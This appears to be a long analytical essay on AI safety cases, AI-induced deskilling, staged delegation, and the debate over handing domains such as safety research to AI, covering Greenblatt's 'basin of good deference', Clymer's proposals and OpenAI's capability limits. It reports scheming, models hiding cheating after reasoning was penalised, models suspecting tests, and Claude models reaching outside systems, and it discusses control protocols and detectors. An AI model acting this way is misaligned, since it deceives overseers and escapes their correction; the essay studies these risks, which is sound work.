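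An argument that an AI is safe because its abilities are limited can still be sound for now. Whoever makes the argument should state which test result would invalidate it, and they need a test hard enough to reveal that result. Ajeya Cotra doubts that companies can do this well yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

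At the plant, a more capable AI would probably make fewer mistakes about relief valves, which would strengthen that part of the safety case. But any claim that the AI isn't skilled enough to get around the software block would become weaker. The managers could run the block on a separate computer that the AI can't reach, but someone would have to keep checking that the two were still separate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

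### How a sound case goes out of date

Suppose the plant's safety case was correct on the day the managers signed it. The AI handled only familiar requests, and just under five errors a year got past the operators. Over the next two years, the developer releases a new version that is better at most things but has twice the error rate on valve requests. The managers also let the AI handle the 500 requests of a new kind, on which it is wrong 10% of the time. The operators, who have seen very few errors, catch a quarter of the AI's errors instead of half.

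The AI now makes 69 errors a year, and about 52 get through, ten times the original number. About 37 of those 52 come from the decision to widen the AI's use. Nobody decided to accept the tenfold increase. Each change may have seemed too small to justify rewriting the safety case.

Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Dominic Gates reported in the *Seattle Times* in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the regulator had assumed a limit of 0.6 degrees, but that Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also move the tail again each time a pilot reset it. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Many other things went wrong, including in the design and in what pilots knew about the system, but an analysis of the final version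 would at least have assessed the actual danger.

Safeguards can also stop covering what people think they cover. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the coverage of a classifier that screens for dangerous use related to chemical and biological weapons. A safety case that cites a safeguard needs evidence that the safeguard still works.

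### Whether people lose the skill to notice errors

The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths during examinations. The centres then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

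The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

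But the study was observational, and the doctors examined different patients in the two periods. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences may have remained. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. Critics noted that total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before its introduction to 1,382 afterwards. If doctors were busier, their workload, rather than AI, may have made them look less carefully.

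The finding is harder to interpret because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it would also be expected if heavier workloads or different patients had lowered detection throughout the second period. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but searched less actively because they were used to having a machine point things out.

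The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever people work with AI, but it is too early to assume that every profession will lose a fifth of its detection rate. The plant could cheaply check whether its engineers' own judgment is declining by having them decide a random sample of requests without the AI each year and comparing their accuracy over time.

### Calibration debt

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the independent evidence justifies. People rely on the system more as they see more satisfactory answers, and serious failures are too rare to correct this. They may not notice the gap until something goes badly wrong.

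The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and its graph of the gap is illustrative. Some evidence is consistent with its argument. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing other flight tasks. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. But that effect appeared within the span of a laboratory study, and Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a chatbot from the start. Few experiments last long enough to show whether reliance keeps rising for months or years.

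Some growth in reliance is also justified, because a month without visible problems is evidence that the AI is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on whether an error would have come to light. Suppose a badly set valve at the plant has a 5% chance of causing a visible problem each month. There is a 54% chance that it causes none in the first year, and a 29% chance that it causes none in two. An operator who relies more on the AI after each quiet month would be doing so on weak evidence.

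Ordinary use lets managers measure only half of the quantity that the debt metaphor suggests they could track. They can see from logs how long operators spend on each of the AI's answers and how often they accept them, but somebody has to check a sample of answers independently to learn how often the operators should have accepted them. This check would reveal undertrust too, which a manager worried only about debt might overlook.

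Kasneci and Kasneci propose that operators justify important decisions in their own words. This could easily become a formality, since an operator can paraphrase the AI. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests a stronger requirement that operators record what would have changed the decision. If an operator writes, "I would have refused if this product gave off gas when heated," a colleague can check whether it does, or submit an altered request and see whether the operator refuses it. Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples from his own projects, which he describes as illustrations, so nobody yet knows whether it would reduce errors.

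### Measures that keep a case valid

The plant can widen the AI's authority in stages. Engineers might decide every request themselves for six months and compare their answers with the AI's, then let it approve requests for one product, and later for several. At 20 minutes a request, engineers would spend about 1,700 hours on the first stage. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend dividing actions by risk, so that low-risk actions are automatic, medium-risk ones need a person's confirmation and high-risk ones need independent verification.

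Aviation offers a well-tested precedent for extending permission in stages. In 1985 American regulators let suitable twin-engine airliners fly up to 120 minutes from the nearest usable airport, up from 60, and in 1988 they extended the limit to 180. The 180-minute limit required a record of about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours, compared with one per 20,000 for the 120-minute limit. This worked partly because crews can't miss an engine shutdown. Waymo's expansion has a similar advantage. The plant lacks this advantage, so it would have to recheck a sample of approvals at each stage to get a useful record.

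Each important change should require renewed approval. When the developer releases a new version, the plant can run it on the 1,500 requests whose answers engineers already know. This takes little work, but the stored requests may differ from current ones, so engineers should also recheck new decisions. If they find no errors in 600 decisions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.5%. Checking that many takes 200 hours, so four updates a year would take up nearly half of one engineer's time. The plant could save money by skipping some updates, but it might miss security fixes.

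Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can get advance approval for specified changes and for the tests it will use to check them, so it doesn't have to start again with each such update. Anthropic tried something comparable in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company argued its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This is efficient as long as people can recognise a model that falls outside the scope. METR (2026) now favours periodic assessments of a whole company over one assessment for each public release. A review tied to public release could also miss unreleased models that companies use internally.

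Planting errors tests whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding fake weapons to the scans of some passengers' bags. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) gives the practice some support. It found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The plant's AI makes about 60 errors in 10,000 requests. Adding 250 planted errors a year would raise the proportion of approvals operators see that are faulty from 0.6% to about 3%, and would measure the operators' detection rate to within about six percentage points.

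Writing 250 convincing errors could take 250 hours, and some must concern new products, where operators are most likely to miss them. The plant also needs a reliable way to stop a planted error before a technician acts on it. Operators may resent the practice if managers use it to punish people, so it would be better to use the results to decide when to reduce the AI's authority.

Practice without the AI takes fewer resources than most of these measures. Deciding every request unaided on one day a month would take engineers about 108 hours a year. Airlines already require pilots to train regularly in simulators, but *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) suggests that the kind of practice matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft held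 up fairly well even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. The plant's engineers should therefore practise working out whether an unusual change is safe, as well as repeating routine calculations. Nobody has shown how much practice would prevent the decline seen in the colonoscopy study, if AI caused that decline.

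Incident reporting can reveal a weak point before it causes an accident. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff, and US regulators waive penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly. Aviation has become safer for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how many accidents these reports have prevented. The main difficulty with AI is that people can report only what they notice. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and reports finding no other incident as serious. Few companies could afford such a search, and Anthropic relied partly on the same family of models it was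 investigating.

Anthropic found the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR, so outside review can help even before the reviewers start work. Outsiders also catch mistakes themselves, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey response. Their access determines how much they can catch and how much the public can learn from their review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access to private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Readers could learn METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

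Outside review can fail when reviewers work from an outdated description, as it did with MCAS despite aviation regulators' long experience. The plant's reviewers should therefore see the version of the AI in use, the current list of its tasks and the results of the planted errors. They also need the authority to suspend the AI's approvals, and the plant needs enough engineers to take over the same day.

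## Whether to hand whole domains over to AI

The chemical plant can take control of its relief valves back from the AI at any time, provided it still employs engineers who know how to set them. Deference goes further, because it means letting AI systems make decisions in a domain where people can no longer effectively check or overrule them. If the managers put an AI in charge of all process safety, it would choose which hazards to study, maintain the database of vessel limits, test new versions of itself and decide when to call an engineer. Someone else may catch a wrong approval when the AI only approves valve settings, but an AI that runs the whole domain also decides what counts as a mistake and who looks for one.

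People can end up deferring to AI without choosing to. In 2025 Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, imagined someone overseeing AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. If checking a task took 5% as long as doing it, the checks would take 2,000 hours a day, enough to occupy 250 people working eight-hour days. One person who clicks "approve" on everything has handed the work over to the AI, even if the company calls this human oversight.

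The dispute is mostly about AI safety research, because whoever does that research shapes the AI that comes next.

### Deferring to the weakest AI that can do the job

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt sets out a plan for deferring to AIs, which would do virtually all the work of developing better successors, dealing with dangers from outside the company and making strategic decisions. He expects that as AI improves, companies that insist on human decisions will fall behind those that don't. He also expects "control" to stop working at some level of AI ability. Control means precautions that would prevent serious harm even if the AI were trying to cause it.

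Deference is a matter of degree in this account. A company could defer on research that is hard to check while people still decide strategy, or defer on some tasks and keep others under control. Full deference means trusting the AI with everything when nobody could stop it if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt says that deferring fully in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. If a company can't buy time, he thinks rushed deference is probably the best strategy left, though he doesn't argue for this in the post.

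He would defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, and whose quality of thought is no better than that of top human experts. Weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming. They are also easier to oversee in training, easier to contain before the handover, and less dangerous if stolen.

A company would mainly give up speed, and Greenblatt thinks the loss would be small. Suppose people need three months to prepare for the handover, and the AIs then have to do research that would take people 20 months. AIs working 20 times as fast as people would finish the research in a month, for a total of four months. AIs working 500 times as fast would finish it in just over a day, for a total of slightly over three months. The first AIs could also decide, after much more study, whether to defer to something smarter.

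### The basin of good deference

The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes they would make their successors wiser and more trustworthy than themselves, and that those successors would do the same. He calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference", comparing the AIs to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin only if it starts inside. To be in the basin, an AI has to be competent, well-intentioned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people officially in charge and doesn't manipulate them.

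A made-up rule shows how this could work. Let x be the share of an AI's important judgements that are unsound, and suppose its successor's share is

x′ = 5x².

The share of an AI's judgements that are unsound shrinks with each successor if it starts below 20%, and grows if it starts above. A starting share of 10% falls to 5%, 1.25% and then 0.08%, while a starting share of 25% rises to 31%, 49% and then 100%.

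Suppose each successor also has new faults in 6% of its judgements, of a kind that its predecessor can't notice. The AI that starts at 10% then has successors at 11%, 12% and 13%. The ninth successor is at 93%, although the first few figures might look stable. Under this rule, if the unnoticeable faults exceed 5%, even a perfect first AI eventually leads to a bad one. Real judgement doesn't reduce to one number, but the example shows why a good start may not be enough if the AIs share a blind spot.

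Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to get into. If the AIs get a good start, he tentatively gives them an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. He expects testing to help developers improve the AIs but not to provide high assurance, and he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the chance of success beforehand.

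He also doubts whether an AI good enough to defer to would still be weak. Deference might require an AI that learns from a few examples as well as top experts do. If such an AI trained on far more material than anyone sees in a lifetime, it could quickly become superhuman, and staying close to the minimum capability needed for deference would then offer little protection. He worries too that the company might ignore the AI's advice to slow down, or train it to stop pointing out the company's recklessness.

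The plan assumes that someone has dealt separately with scheming and with other problems that could make tests badly misleading, such as tampered training data or an AI that acts differently because it recognises a test. That is a lot to assume, given that newer Anthropic models suspected tests more often than older ones did. Greenblatt thinks that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk would come from scheming. On the path he expects by default, he thinks somewhat more of it comes from AIs that lack the necessary judgement, skill or commitment.

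### What Clymer would want to see first

Clymer had proposed "passing the buck" to AI a year earlier. He compared AI oversight with human oversight rather than asking whether AI oversight was safe in absolute terms. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms, so removing them could reduce risk. He argued that it would if the AIs were at least as capable as human researchers in every way that matters for safety and kept behaving as well as they had in tests.

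A company could assess an AI's capability much as it assesses job applicants, with interviews and trial projects. Trust is harder to establish. Clymer wanted evidence that the AIs were not faking good behaviour and that the tests resembled the work the AIs would do afterwards. Nobody can test AIs on decades of work, so he suggested lengthening the test projects in small steps. AIs that people had tested on three-month projects would test their successors on six-month projects, and so on.

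Eight doublings turn three months into 64 years. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving trustworthiness, all eight would succeed about 66% of the time. At 99% a step, the figure would be about 92%. Clymer replies that errors need not build up, because trustworthy AIs would look for them and fix them. This is the same hope as Greenblatt's basin, and both are weaker if the AIs can't see some of the errors.

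Clymer also wanted other kinds of evidence in case the AIs were less trustworthy than they seemed. In one approach, AIs do several years' worth of research on whether to hand over, while people read samples of their logs. A separate team plants sabotage in some of the logs to test the readers and their monitoring software. If the readers and software catch the sabotage, and more supervised research seems unlikely to change the AIs' answer, the company has some reason to accept that answer.

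Clymer argues that people who can't tell a good safety argument from a bad one may still be able to train an AI to produce good ones. They can judge how the AI changes its mind when it gets new evidence, compare this with how the most reasonable people do it, and then let the AI think for much longer than they can. This seems right up to a point, but reasoning habits that work well for three months could still go wrong over decades, or in a subject where new evidence is rare.

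A company also needs a plan for when it catches an AI scheming. Training the AI until the detector stops going off may only teach it to hide its scheming, much as penalising suspicious reasoning taught a model to cheat without mentioning it. A safer policy is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject whole training methods. Suppose half of the available methods produce a schemer, and the detector catches 90% of schemers without raising false alarms. If the company tries methods at random, the first AI to pass has about a 9% chance of being a schemer, however many AIs failed before it. But if the company adjusts its methods after each failure, it may end up with one that produces a schemer the detector misses.

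### Plausible work that solves the wrong problem

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* summarises the view of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that catastrophe is more likely to come through "slop" than through scheming. In this scenario, early AIs produce safety work that looks convincing but doesn't solve the problems of stronger AI, and people persuade themselves that it does. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that safety research could fail without sabotage.

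Greenblatt doesn't dismiss this. His plan needs AIs that work hard and well on questions where nobody can check the answers. He expects commercial pressure to partly achieve this, since customers will pay for good work that is moderately hard to check. The rest would require tests in fields where the examiners know more than the AI. Like Carlsmith, he would withhold known results from an AI's training data. He also suggests using two AI safety organisations' unpublished conceptual research, which no AI could have read.

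This is a good reply for settled questions, but success on settled questions may not carry over to open ones, as with Carlsmith's experiments. Greenblatt himself says the main difficulty is that in some fields people would need many months or years to check a multi-year project.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes another path, in which AIs only slightly better than people do enormous harm because institutions ignore obvious warnings. One of the essay's examples is a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of a reward, so that training pushed a model towards the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Mistakes like this don't show that companies will bungle a handover, but they matter because Greenblatt's figure of 90% applies only if companies give the first AIs a good start. Such mistakes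 also suggest that deferring to a weaker AI is only a partial safeguard.

### Judgement that lags behind skill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, worries that AI's technical ability may grow faster than its philosophical and strategic judgement. Technical work usually provides clear feedback that developers can use to train AI, while philosophy provides very little, and people don't understand well how they make progress in it. An AI might therefore be able to build a more powerful successor before it can judge whether doing so is a good idea.

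Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which fits this concern. That was only one kind of task and the gap may close, but designing evaluations is the sort of work a company would hand over to AI.

Wei Dai also separates safety problems that leaders can recognise from ones that are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they recognise looks unsolved. Once those problems look solved, they may release it even though the obscure ones remain. Work on the recognised problems can then do harm by bringing the release forward. A handover could go wrong in the same way, since an AI might pass all of the company's tests when none of them covers the crucial problem.

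A related objection is that safety researchers disagree so much that nobody knows what good judgement would be. Greenblatt thinks that judgement as good as that of thoughtful researchers would be enough, and his examples include people with views as different as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI. He thinks poorer judgement might make the work five times slower without ruining it. He also argues that any plan that relies on human researchers has the same problem, and that people could keep the strategic decisions until later AIs were ready for them.

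AIs shouldn't have to be wiser than the people they replace, but the speed and scale of the handover also matter. Greenblatt imagines up to hundreds of thousands of AIs working at perhaps 50 times human speed, so each could do more than 12 years of work in three months. A group of people with a blind spot might take a decade to build much on it, and someone outside the group could point it out in the meantime.

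### Mistakes at the edge of competence

Even an AI with good intentions and good judgement would make mistakes. People and machines learn to do new things partly by failing at them, and existing knowledge makes failures less frequent but does not eliminate them. A more capable AI would take on harder tasks, so some of its work would always be at the edge of its ability. Its mistakes could also do more damage. If it made half as many errors as its predecessor but each did ten times as much damage, it would do five times as much harm. People might be unable to recognise these mistakes, let alone correct them.

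One reply is that a very capable AI could get most of the practice it needs from existing records and simulations, so it would need few real-world failures. It could also recognise that an experiment was beyond its abilities and wait until it knew more. The universe will last a long time, so a delay of some years would usually do little harm compared with an irreversible accident.

Both replies depend on the AI recognizing where its competence ends. Current models vary widely in how often they guess when they lack a fact, so greater ability doesn't seem to guarantee that they will. The second reply also depends on the AI having time to wait, but the usual reason for deferring to AI is that competitors won't wait.

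### Limiting ability until assurance catches up

The alternative is to keep AI from getting too far ahead of people until they have good reason to trust it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

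Altman and Brockman argue that alignment alone would not make a handover safe. Even if developers aligned an AI perfectly, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Greenblatt would answer that a corrigible AI would choose to keep people in charge. The disagreement is over whether people who can't follow an AI's work can still meaningfully direct it.

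An agreed limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

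Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes someone at METR who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because companies keep getting more ability from the same computing power.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he warned that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them to focus more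 on reinforcement learning.

These are good reasons to combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do. Measuring safeguards may be harder. METR found Anthropic's published case inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and a threshold means little if each company decides for itself that its safeguards are sufficient. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since the proposal asks companies to stop at each threshold, but it will be hard to refute until a company does so.

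Anthropic has taken smaller steps. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, which amounts to growth of about 9% in 14 days and 30% in six weeks. The six-week delay gives researchers useful time. Two weeks is enough to catch an obvious problem, but far too short for the trials that Greenblatt and Clymer describe.

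### What would change people's minds

The two sides agree on more than it may seem, although Greenblatt would welcome a slowdown and OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They disagree about what to do when an AI's work has become too hard to check and stopping seems to have serious drawbacks.

Much depends on whether an AI that is trustworthy on work people can check is also trustworthy on work they can't. Greenblatt proposes studying this by training AIs under deliberately weakened supervision, then grading them with better supervision that was not used in training. If the AIs behaved equally well however weak the supervision, sceptics would have less reason to fear slop. If their work got steadily worse as supervision weakened but still looked good to the weak supervisors, supporters of deference should expect to be misled in the same way. If an AI trained only on old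 texts noticed an important problem that people identified only later, that would be evidence against Wei Dai's concern, while repeated failures to do so would support it.

They also differ on whether people could reverse a bad handover. Greenblatt would have the AIs keep reassessing how deference was going and bring people back if that seemed better. This would help little if the AIs were bad at judging how deference was going. Companies could find out more by handing over one limited domain for a few months and then taking it back. If people could resume the work within days and find faults that a separate team had planted, deferring in that domain would look much less risky. Failure would strengthen the case for limits. But no such drill could show that people could take back control from an AI that had already built several generations of successors.

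Delaying a handover can also do harm, because a less careful developer may get ahead and people may die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Greenblatt would compare how much another month of preparation improves safety with how much harm the delay does. For example, a handover today might have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, which a month's work would cut to 25%. If the month itself carries a 2% risk of catastrophe from other sources, waiting reduces the total risk to 26.5%. If the work would only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the same wait would raise the total to 10.8%.

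An agreement that other developers kept could change that last answer. If it reduced the outside risk from 2% a month to 0.5%, waiting would lower the total risk from 10% to about 9.5%. Supporters of limits should be worried if developers without safeguards catch up within weeks of a pause, or if pauses don't measurably improve safety. Supporters of early deference should be more willing to wait if rivals keep to the limits and outsiders can verify that they do. Anthropic's six-week delay will provide a little evidence on both points.
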